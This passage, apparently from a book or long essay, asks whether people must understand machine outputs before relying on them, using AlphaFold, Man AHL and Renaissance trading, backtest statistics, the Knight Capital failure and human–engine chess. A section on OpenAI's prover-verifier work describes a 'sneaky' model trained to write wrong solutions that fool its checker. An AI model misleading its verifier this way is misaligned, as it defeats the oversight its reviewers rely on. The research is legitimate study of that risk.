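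Economists disagree about which proteins laboratories now study. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, followed 530,495 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence with those it predicts poorly. After the release, deposits rose by 41 per cent for proteins that the predictions covered fully, and by 64 per cent for follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that appeared tended to be of close relatives of solved proteins. These increases are relative to poorly predicted proteins, so they are consistent with the flat total that Hill and Stein found if laboratories moved effort from poorly predicted proteins to well predicted ones.

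Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. The share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release and by late 2024 was 4.4 points above the old trend. Hassabis and colleagues cite an Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which found that researchers using AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more novel structures. Part of the disagreement comes from how novelty is defined. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if no earlier deposit had a closely similar sequence, while Mohnen and Gans also measure how distant a protein is from its nearest solved relative. The studies by Mohnen and Gans, Hill and Stein, and Sun and colleagues are all working papers or preprints, so the direction of research remains unsettled, but none of them finds that experiments declined.

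A decline in experimental structure determination would also have made it harder to test predictions against experiment. CASP compares predictions with newly solved structures that entrants have not seen, and it can test a program on unfamiliar kinds of protein only if laboratories keep solving the structures of such proteins.

### Where nobody runs the experiment

Laboratories have determined the structures of about 130,000 distinct proteins, roughly one for every 1,500 predictions in the AlphaFold database. Large computational projects go furthest in using predictions without experiments. Bertoni and colleagues have added 361 million domain annotations to the database, covering over 165 million proteins. Other programs made these annotations by dividing the predicted structures into domains and matching them to known families. Each annotation comes with quality measures, including the average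 pLDDT, but these can't reveal every fault. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with the June 2025 version of the standard sequence database. AlphaFold had made those predictions from sequences that curators later revised, and pLDDT doesn't measure whether the sequence is correct. The AlphaFold database has since been updated to match the revised sequences.

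Biologists outside the specialty are another large group. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* (2025) notes that people who don't determine protein structures themselves now commonly show them in talks, a change that happened quickly. Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Many of these scientists test what a predicted structure implies without checking the structure itself.

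Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, wanted to know how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. It had found Bouncer, an essential protein on the egg. AlphaFold helped the team identify a sperm protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown, and propose that it joins two others in a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team then tested this with further experiments before publishing in 2024. Such experiments can succeed even if the predicted atoms are somewhat out of place, so they test the biological claim more than the structure.

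Drug research shows no comparable shift. Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of candidate molecules against newly predicted proteins, although their data are noisy and omit what companies keep private. They think more basic research has to come before such tests. Researchers who fit a molecule to a protein need side-chain detail, where AlphaFold2 is weakest, so they have good reason to measure the structure experimentally.

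Reviewers may also put pressure on structural biologists to skip experiments. Read and colleagues mention recent anecdotal reports that some reviewers of papers and grant applications believe AlphaFold has made experimental structural biology redundant. A laboratory that loses its funding for that reason cannot choose to do the experiment, but the steady number of deposits up to early 2024 suggests that funding refusals of this kind were not yet common.

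## What trading firms and regulators required of models they could not explain

Trading firms have no blind test like CASP, because the only prices nobody has seen are future ones. Before risking money on a model, a firm can only backtest it on past prices, which its builders already know. Better evidence comes only from live trading, where a mistake costs money.

### The system that Man AHL held back

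Around 2012, engineers in the computer-driven AHL unit of Man Group, a London hedge fund company, had built a machine-learning system that did very well in simulations, but they couldn't explain its trades. Man usually moved promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), its executives kept this one in testing until 2014. Luke Ellis, who later became chief executive, worried that clients would not accept "I can't tell you why" when Man inevitably lost some of their money. He seems to have wanted reasons mainly to explain losses afterwards, rather than to check beforehand whether the system was right.

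In 2014 Nick Granger, a portfolio manager with a doctorate in mathematical logic, gave the system a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran, then increased the amount in steps. The system made a profit at each step. By 2015 it contributed roughly half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of Man's biggest funds, although it controlled only a small part of the assets. Risk.net's *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that the firm also tried new models first with seed capital set aside for research. By then the firm had clients' money in machine learning, but only seed capital in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

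Granger judged the system by its results and raised the stakes gradually to limit the loss from an early mistake. This was a weak statistical test. Before costs, a worthless strategy makes money in any one period about half the time, so about one in eight would do so three times in a row. The fund's returns don't show whether the system worked either, because it managed only part of the fund. *Hedge Funds Beware* (Kumar and Hall, 2016) reports that AHL Dimension returned an average of 7.1 per cent a year over three years, against 3.2 per cent for the average hedge fund. In 2016, however, the fund was down 3.1 per cent while the average fund was up 4.2 per cent.

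At Man, a person examined unusual trades before the system could carry them out, and engineers used an "autopsy tool" to study why it had made certain decisions. But Ellis told Bloomberg that people had to "trust the process", since a system they fully understood would not be machine learning. Granger said he enjoyed not knowing the reasons, because it meant the system was finding things he didn't know.

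Clients seemed untroubled, and the fund's assets more than quintupled between the start of 2014 and 2017. But Ellis had expected clients to demand reasons after a serious loss, and they had not yet suffered one. He and Granger were also describing a success, and firms have little reason to tell reporters about the many trading algorithms that fail.

### Renaissance: statements and legends

Renaissance Technologies, an American firm whose Medallion fund has earned returns that rivals have not matched, is the usual example of trading without an explanation. According to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, the firm's founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, began in 1978 by looking for patterns in currencies himself. About a decade later another mathematician, René Carmona, persuaded him to let an algorithm search for them and to trade even when people could not see the logic.

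Robert Mercer, who later helped to run the firm, gave the best-known defence of this policy. The blog A Wealth of Common Sense quotes him as saying that signals the firm had traded for fifteen years "make no sense", and that "otherwise someone else would have found them". By this argument, rivals will also find any signal that has a good explanation, so its profit may not last.

Mercer's remark reached the blog second-hand, and the evidence for other well-known details is weaker still. He "allegedly told a friend" that Medallion was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. If that is true, the firm would not need to explain its trades to know it had an edge. Over a million independent trades, the standard error of the success rate is 0.05 percentage points, so an edge of 0.75 points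 is 15 standard errors. Renaissance declined to comment for that article and for Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*, which relied on more than two dozen interviews with colleagues, competitors and acquaintances.

The firm also decides which signals outsiders hear about. For example, it found that buying on sunny mornings and selling a little later produced a gain, but let this become public because the gain was too small to cover the cost of trading. Outsiders can therefore learn little from such stories about the signals it uses.

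More direct testimony suggests that the firm's staff checked their work in other ways. Sileret's *Renaissance Technologies*, a page of collected remarks, quotes one speaker whose fund employed seven PhDs just to clean and organise data. He says that the technique may look easy, but that it takes smart people to avoid stupid mistakes, such as failing to notice when results are "obviously rubbish". A researcher can spot such results without knowing why a signal works, but needs some idea of what a plausible result looks like.

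### Why a backtest is a weak check

A firm that tests 100 independent, worthless strategies on ten years of prices can expect the best one to show a return of about 8 per cent a year by luck alone. This assumes that each strategy's returns typically vary by 10 percentage points from year to year, so the standard error of its average annual return is 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which is zero for worthless strategies.

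The expected luck in the best result grows with the number of strategies tested, from about 3.2 standard errors for 1,000 strategies to 4.9 for a million. A backtest that beats zero by 2.5 standard errors is good evidence if it was the only one the firm ran, but no evidence if it was the best of 100. An investor who sees only the best backtest can't tell how many others the firm ran.

The usual remedy is an out-of-sample trial, in which researchers choose a strategy on one part of the data and test it on another. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) shows how this can fail. Its example strategy buys shares whose ticker symbols, the codes that identify them on an exchange, have S as the third letter, and bets against those with U. The strategy did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015, so it would have passed such a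 trial. It returned nearly 6 per cent a year, gained almost 50 per cent in the financial crisis and needed little trading.

Arnott and colleagues found a strategy based on the letters in ticker symbols by searching thousands of letter combinations, though those letters have nothing to do with a company's prospects. Among 2,000 worthless and independent strategies, about 45 will have average returns at least two standard errors above zero in the first period, and about one of those will do it again in the second. Held-out data is no longer a fresh test if researchers try many strategies on it or revise a strategy after it fails there. Arnott and colleagues conclude that the only true out-of-sample test is live trading.

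Researchers can also correct for the number of trials. The simplest correction multiplies the probability that a single worthless strategy would do so well by the number of strategies tried, then converts the answer back into standard errors:

| Best backtest, in standard errors | After correction for 100 trials | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 100% |

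In *Backtesting* (2015), Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu call the common practice of halving every backtested result a serious mistake, because it is too harsh on the best strategies and too lenient on marginal ones. Any correction works only if the firm knows how many strategies its researchers tried, including those they abandoned after a quick look.

### Must a strategy have a reason first?

Arnott and colleagues want researchers to state an economic reason for a strategy before they test it. A reason invented afterwards doesn't count, because researchers could also have invented one for the opposite result. Arnott and colleagues also say that a machine-learning system "cannot be a black box", and that managers should know what to expect from it.

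Arithmetic shows what the prior reason adds. Suppose that a strategy that really works has an expected backtest result of two standard errors, so that half of such strategies pass a hurdle of two. About 2.3 per cent of worthless ones also pass. Whether a strategy that passes is likely to be real then depends on how many good ones there were to begin with:

| 1,000 strategies tested | Hurdle, in standard errors | Real ones that pass | Worthless ones that pass | Share of passes that are real |
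|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 really work | 2 | 5 | 23 | 18% |
| 200 really work | 2 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 10 really work | 3.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |

If economic reasoning can raise the share of good candidates from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, it helps the firm more than a much higher hurdle, which also rejects nine of the ten strategies that work.

A defender of machine learning can reply that the need for reasons depends on how much data there is. With ten times as many independent observations, the expected result for a strategy that works would rise from two standard errors to 6.3. Almost all the good strategies would then pass the higher hurdle, and the firm could do without reasons. Someone who trades thousands of times a day may have enough data for this. A fund that rebalances monthly does not, because good US share data go back only about 55 years, or fewer than 700 months. Arnott and colleagues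 largely accept this, since they think machine learning is especially promising for high-frequency trading.

Old data are also less useful if the market has changed, so ten times as much history may provide much less than ten times as much evidence. Anthony Ledford, Man AHL's chief scientist, spoke to IBTimes UK for *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning*. The article contrasts an unambiguous picture of a cat with financial data, where the signal is faint and the correlations between assets keep shifting.

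The case for economic reasons has weaknesses too. As Arnott and colleagues admit, researchers who propose a reason "in advance" have lived through the market history on which they will test it, so their hypotheses are partly fitted to the past. A plausible reason also doesn't guarantee that profits will last. Arnott and colleagues cite a study of eight of the most popular investment factors, characteristics of shares meant to predict higher returns. The factors earned an average of 5.8 per cent a year before academics published them and 2.4 per cent afterwards. Some of that drop may come from overfitted backtests and some from investors crowding into the same trades.

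Mercer's argument is strongest against the second cause, since investors are less likely to crowd into a trade that looks senseless, but the ticker-symbol strategy looks senseless too. The statistical hurdle does not separate these cases well when data are scarce. Arnott and colleagues describe a search through 2.1 million share strategies, of which 17 survived strict statistical corrections. One of these divided a measure of debt and preferred stock by the rent a company expected to owe four years later. Its statistical significance nearly met the standard physicists used for the Higgs boson, yet the researchers who found it saw little or no economic sense in any of the 17.

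Practitioners seem to treat economic reasoning as one check among several. *Investment Model Validation*, published by the research foundation of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, gives it a chapter alongside others on cross-validation, simulated market histories and stress tests. Arnott and colleagues say that an elaborate model should replace a simple one only if it performs better by an economically significant amount, so in effect they accept some loss of clarity in return for enough extra performance.

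### Controls that work without reasons

A firm can also limit the loss from a bad trade. If a strategy may hold at most *L* dollars' worth of shares and their price moves against it by a fraction *m*, it loses at most about *L* × *m*, even if no one can explain the trade. With a $2 million limit, a 10 per cent move costs at most about $200,000. Man set such exposure caps for its systems, along with limits on volatility and trading costs. Firms can also install a kill switch, which cancels a program's open orders and stops it from sending new ones.

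US regulators made controls of this kind compulsory for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in November 2010, in SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), obliges a broker to have controls reasonably designed to:

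- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates
- send immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff.

The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Nobody has to explain why a program placed an order. The broker has to stop orders over the limits and can let through those within them, whether or not the trades are sensible.

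The European Union's technical standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require similar limits on prices, order sizes and messages. Firms must also test their algorithms, review them every year and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The EU comes slightly closer to asking for reasons, because a firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, though this is much less than knowing why an algorithm made a particular trade.

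### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, sold for a penny. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the crash to a seller. Officials later confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the seller was the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

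At 2:32 pm, with traders already nervous about Greece, the firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It sold faster when volume rose, even if the volume came from frightened traders passing contracts to one another. The US government later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with deceptive orders, but economists dispute how much he contributed.

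The program had no price limit, and the stock market, unlike the futures market, had no automatic pause. The futures market's pause stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices then stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that shares kept falling during the same period. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the stock exchanges soon proposed something similar. In testimony that month, the SEC's chair said the proposal would stop trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10 per cent in the preceding five.

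Knight Capital, a large US broker, failed two years later, when the market access rule was already in force. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician preparing its order router for a new trading scheme copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that counted how many shares the function had already bought or sold, and nobody had retested the function. On 1 August 2012 the new scheme's orders activated this old function, which kept sending orders because the count no longer stopped it.

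In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted long and short positions combined, and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While the router was running, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them malfunction too.

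Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that received these positions, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. It also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for shutting the router down. An earlier compliance review had concluded that the firm met the new rule, largely by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

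Neither disaster involved a machine-learning model. Anyone could have understood Waddell & Reed's selling rule, and a programmer who reread Knight's old code could have found the fault. Being able to explain the programs did not prevent either disaster, because nobody checked what the programs would do in unusual conditions and no automatic limit stopped them in time.

### Delay, a higher price and a limit on losses

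The market access rule never required reasons for a model's trades. Renaissance apparently did ask for reasons at first and later stopped, though the evidence is second-hand. Because Man's system gave no reasons for its trades, the firm tested it for about two extra years and then started slowly with small sums. Man's caution is evidence against the view that people stop checking as soon as a machine wins, although by 2014 the system had won only in simulations.

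Exposure limits set how much a firm can lose before a program has to stop, but they don't show whether the program should run at all. This matters most for a strategy that loses slowly. If a strategy loses 2 per cent a year on average and its returns vary by 10 percentage points from year to year, it may never breach a limit on position size, and its losses would take about 100 years to reach two standard errors. Someone who understood why the strategy was supposed to work might notice much sooner that the reason no longer held.

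## What it costs to use only moves a human can follow

Man AHL's two-year delay cost the firm whatever its system would have earned in that time, a sum that outsiders can't calculate. The effect of caution is easier to measure in chess. Those who think winning displaces checking claim that players who use only moves they can follow will lose to players who use any move the engine recommends. If so, the loss should show in their results. The Elo formula, *E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), converts a rating difference *D* into an expected score *E*. Suppose a player gives up 200 points of strength by using only moves they can follow against an otherwise equal opponent. Then *D* is −200, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 24 per cent.

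| Strength given up | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 43% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

It is harder to estimate how many rating points a player loses by using only moves they can follow. Stockfish's lead of nearly 800 points over Carlsen's peak rating overstates the loss, because people playing without an engine mostly use moves they can justify but also miscalculate lines, leave pieces undefended when tired and overlook good moves. A player who consulted an engine and refused only the moves they couldn't follow would avoid most of these errors and lose far fewer points.

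The loss also depends on whether the opponent accepts the same restriction. If both players do, neither gains an advantage, which is why the ban on engines during tournament games doesn't lower anyone's ranking. A player who is the only one to insist on reasons takes the full loss. Outside competitive games, even a shared restriction causes a loss, since biologists who all refused unexplained predictions would have fewer structures to work with.

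Finally, the effect of restricting a machine to moves a human can follow depends on who acts on its recommendations. If the machine acts alone, the restriction can only make it weaker, because nobody has to follow its moves as it plays. If a person has to approve each step or carry out the plan without further help, they may handle a move better when they understand it.

### A person who approves each move

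In 1998 Kasparov organised a match in León, Spain, in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each use a chess program during the games. Kasparov recalls that the programs guarded against tactical blunders, which left the players free to plan. The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without engines a month earlier. He concluded that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to establish that, but if he was right, the engine replaced one of his skills instead of adding to it.

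Seven years later the site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone. According to Kasparov, Hydra, a specially built chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four engines, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his colleague, rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. Their opponents included grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. By the Elo formula, the amateurs would be expected to score about one point in 300 games against such players without computers.

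Some people suspected that the pair had secret help, perhaps from Kasparov himself, but he denied it. He said that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong human with a worse process, because the amateurs were skilled at making their computers look deeply into the right positions.

The 2005 result suggests that good management of the engines added strength but following the reasons for their moves did not, although people sometimes cite it to show that human understanding improves a machine's play. Players rated 1685 and 1398 can't have understood the engines' moves better than grandmasters did. They could, however, use machines to check machines, by comparing four engines and spending more computing time where the answers differed. The evidence is thin, since the weaker side often wins a four-game final, although the amateurs had also come through a qualifying round.

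*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an online study from the University at Buffalo, made a broader comparison, based on the quality of moves instead of results. It used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate every move in 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers playing alone, all between 2005 and 2008. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's first choice, but came out slightly behind the computers on average error per move. This suggests that when the teams didn't play Stockfish's first choice, their moves were probably worse than the computers' moves in the same situation. The study cannot show how much of the teams' success came from the people and how much from extra hardware.

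Any advantage the people gave did not last. Hydra's own team won the second tournament in the series, and in a 2017 event a program finished first, with the best human–engine team third. *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live*, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in December 2017 after AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, declared that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams, which players call centaurs. The match was weak evidence for this, because AlphaZero had beaten another engine, not a team. A contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* disagrees, claiming that the strongest player is a person with a dedicated machine, endgame tablebases and opening analysis deepened over years, and that AlphaZero would struggle to win a single game against such a player. Even if that is true, the draws may be due to the stored analysis.

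Simple arithmetic shows how a person can go from helping an engine to hindering it without getting any worse. Suppose the person reviews every move and replaces those they distrust. Let *m* be the share of the engine's moves that are mistakes, *h* the share of those mistakes that the person catches, and *g* the share of good moves that the person wrongly rejects. If catching a mistake gains as much as rejecting a good move loses, the review adds strength only when

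*m* × *h* > (1 − *m*) × *g*

If the engine errs on 10 per cent of its moves and the person catches half of these errors, the person can wrongly reject about one good move in 18 and still break even. If the engine errs on 1 per cent, the limit is about one in 200. These figures are invented, but they show why rejecting every move one can't follow does more harm as engines improve, even if it could have been a useful filter in 1998.

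### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. Its world championship is therefore a long-running test of people who have plenty of time to decide whether to approve a machine's moves. Players used to win many games. Hans Berliner, for example, won the fifth championship, which ended in 1968, with 12 more wins than losses.

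Recent finals look very different. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he won one game because his opponent apparently made a clerical error in registering a move, and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the final ended in an ordinary win.

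No game in the next final was won through play. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that 126 of its 136 games were drawn. The other ten were wins for the opponents of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, who died during the event, and those ten players shared the title. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, opened a thread on a chess-programming forum by remarking that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. While the final was still under way, one contributor to the thread expected that the only win might come from a player making a slip in copying the engine's move.

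If each game had a 2.4 per cent or greater chance of being decisive, a run of 126 draws would happen less than once in 20 tries. Even if the better player won every decisive game, a rate of 2.4 per cent would give that player an expected score of about 51.2 per cent, equivalent to a lead of only 8 Elo points. So any differences in how these players worked, including whether they copied the engine or tried to understand it, had very little effect on their results.

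The people may still have contributed something. Chess is probably a draw with good play, and once both sides play well enough to hold the draw, extra skill doesn't change the score. The organisers of the main engine championship avoid this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. A match between human–engine teams and engines alone from such positions would be a fairer test of what the human adds.

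The draws also limit how many points a player can lose by choosing only moves they understand. In the 33rd final, a correspondence player who did this, and used an engine to confirm that each move kept the draw, would have lost nothing. The Elo table above assumes that weaker play loses points, but between players this close to perfect play, a small concession often loses none, provided someone can measure its size. The player needs the engine for that measurement, so their choice still depends on the engine's track record.

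Players do say they contribute something. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game he won before engines used neural networks. A respected opening book recommended castling, and engines also recommended it because White would remain a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could blockade the dark squares in the resulting ending and hold the draw. He moved a rook instead, reached a different ending and won. This is the clearest case of a person who followed the reasons playing better than the engine recommended. In a 2017 game he won with a new bishop move that at first glance seemed to lose a piece. He calls it "human inspired and computer confirmed". Anand reached the same position a month later and played a different move.

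Edwards thinks the new engines have removed most of these opportunities for human skill. He checked his old games with these engines and found serious errors in almost all the games. He thinks a person's main hope is to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns. He tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov, planning to force Osipov to advance one pawn, step by step, until White's rooks could break through. It took him 37 moves to make the pawn advance one square. He believed he could force it further, but not within the 50 moves that the rules allow without a capture or pawn move. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

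A TalkChess discussion, *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, quotes the champion describing a sequence of moves that "no computer would consider or find". He may be right, but the sequence didn't win, so the game doesn't show that it was better than what an engine would have played. The participant who posted the comment hoped that people could still contribute, and wondered how engines would evaluate the analysis in five years.

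A more modest human contribution is to choose between moves that an engine rates almost equally. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, says that it would be "daft" to take the top one arbitrarily and recommends studying how grandmasters have played similar structures. In such positions, a player who insists on a move they can follow gives up almost nothing by the engine's own evaluation.

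Some qualified players seem to have lost interest in this kind of contest. Tani reports that the 34th final began with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to play. He suggests delaying the 35th for the same reason. But entries for the federation's title-norm tournaments, where players earn their titles, rose by about 6 per cent in 2024.

### A person who has to play on alone

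At an ordinary tournament the engine is gone when the memorized moves run out. The best move for an engine may then be a poor one for a person. Suppose that a sharp move wins 80 per cent of the time if the next move is exact but only 30 per cent otherwise, while a quiet move wins 65 per cent and 60 per cent in the same two cases. An engine that will find the exact follow-up should play the sharp move. A player who finds it 30 per cent of the time wins

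0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 per cent

of games after the sharp move, but 61.5 per cent after the quiet one. The sharp move is the better choice only for players who find the follow-up at least two times in three.

To choose moves in this way, a program must predict what a weaker player will do, whereas standard engines assume good play from both sides. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, introduces Maia, a program trained on tens of millions of games to choose the move that a person of a given rating would play, mistakes included. It uses no search. The weakest version, Maia 1100, imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a successor that covers different levels of skill in a single model.

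In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired Maia 1100 with a much stronger program and tested the team in two formats. In the tag team, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", a format popular with grandmasters and amateurs, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak one (the hand) chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a suboptimal piece because it suits his partner.

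The researchers built three kinds of strong partner:

- The tree agent adds search to Maia. It looks ahead using Maia's own predictions, so it expects the mistakes its partner will make.
- The expector agent uses a strong engine's evaluations, but averages them over what its teammate and opponents are likely to do in the next moves.
- The attuned agent is a version of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, retrained on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

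Each of the three agents played with Maia against a team of standard Leela and Maia, over at least 1,000 games. All three beat Leela's team in both formats. The expector did best in the tag team, with about 66 per cent of the points, and the tree agent did best in hand and brain, with about 60 per cent. Leela beat all three heavily in ordinary one-on-one chess, where the expector scored 14 per cent and the tree agent 0.5 per cent.

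By the Elo formula, the expector was about 315 points weaker than Leela when playing alone but about 115 points better as a partner in the tag team. The tree agent was roughly 900 points weaker alone, an imprecise estimate because its score was so low, and about 70 points better in hand and brain. The scores in ordinary chess give an idea of how much playing strength is lost by using a partner-friendly program where the machine acts alone. They probably overstate the loss from making moves easy to follow, because the tree agent contains no strong engine and a better design might lose less.

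Hamade and colleagues traced the tag-team gain to individual moves by measuring how much each move reduced its side's chance of winning. The expector's moves lost 1.37 percentage points on average, slightly worse than Leela's 1.16. But Maia, the weak player, lost only 3.37 points per move with the expector as its partner, against 4.21 with Leela. Maia's improvement of 0.84 points was four times as large as the expector's extra loss of 0.21. The researchers also tried Maia as the senior partner, which ruled out the explanation that a weak player simply does better beside another weak one.

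Part of the gain came from the expector steering games towards positions where the weak player on the opposing team made mistakes, rather than from helping a teammate. A person facing a strong opponent with no weak partner would not get this benefit. The partners were also simulated, all at one very low level. A grandmaster finds many more of the follow-ups that an engine relies on, so a partner-friendly engine should help a grandmaster less.

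The researchers call a move interpretable if a weaker player can continue effectively after it. They chose this test partly because some chess moves may have no short explanation. A move can pass even if the weaker player doesn't know why it was good. Their experiment shows that moves that are easy to continue from add strength when someone else must play on, but it doesn't show whether understanding the reasons would add more.

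### What legible answers cost a language model

For programs that write out solutions in words, a solution is followable if a reader can tell whether it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) called this legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* and measured it on grade-school mathematics problems. A language model trained only to reach correct answers became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. An earlier version, which had learned from mathematics written by people, was easier to check but less accurate.

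They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A larger one, the prover, received a random role for each problem. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers repeated this in rounds so the verifier kept training on new misleading solutions. They wanted the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject wrong ones from any prover of the same type, but neural networks satisfy both conditions only approximately.

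The resulting model was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". The gap narrowed in later rounds but did not close. People also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had involved only the small verifier. The researchers were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people.

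However, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its errors grew subtler with each round. A solution that reads clearly may still be wrong, and a model trained to convince a checker can learn to mislead it. The training also required problems with known answers, which a patient reader could have solved unaided. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by requiring legible solutions to problems that people cannot solve, where legibility would be most useful.

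Whether the tax is worth paying depends on what a mistake costs. In the review formula above, legibility training should raise *h*, the share of mistakes that the reader catches, and lower *g*, the share of good answers wrongly rejected. The price is a higher *m*, because the model errs more often. In chess, a missed mistake and a rejected good move cost about the same. If a missed mistake costs *c* times as much as a rejected good answer, the condition for review to be worthwhile becomes

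*m* × *h* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *g*

If *m* is 1 per cent, *c* is 10 and the reader catches half the mistakes, the reader can wrongly reject one good answer in 20, rather than one in 200, before the review does more harm than good. The value of *c* may be much larger for someone who reviews a program's code before running it on a bank's accounts. If nobody reads the solutions, *h* is zero and the user has a less accurate model with no benefit from review.

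## Whether players came to understand the moves they copied

Players who refuse every move they don't understand lose points, but they can avoid this by playing the move now and working out the reasons later. If most players do this, they accept moves without checking the reasons only for a time; otherwise, they still rely on the engine's track record even for moves they have played hundreds of times.

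Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers look for its effects in positions that players can't have memorized.

### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. (The lead author is Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher, not the player Shin Jin-seo.) They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that players learn from engines mainly in that part. For each move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the probability of winning after its move and after the player's, simulating 10,000 continuations. The researchers then calculated a quality index:

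quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 49 per cent, the player scores 97. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100.

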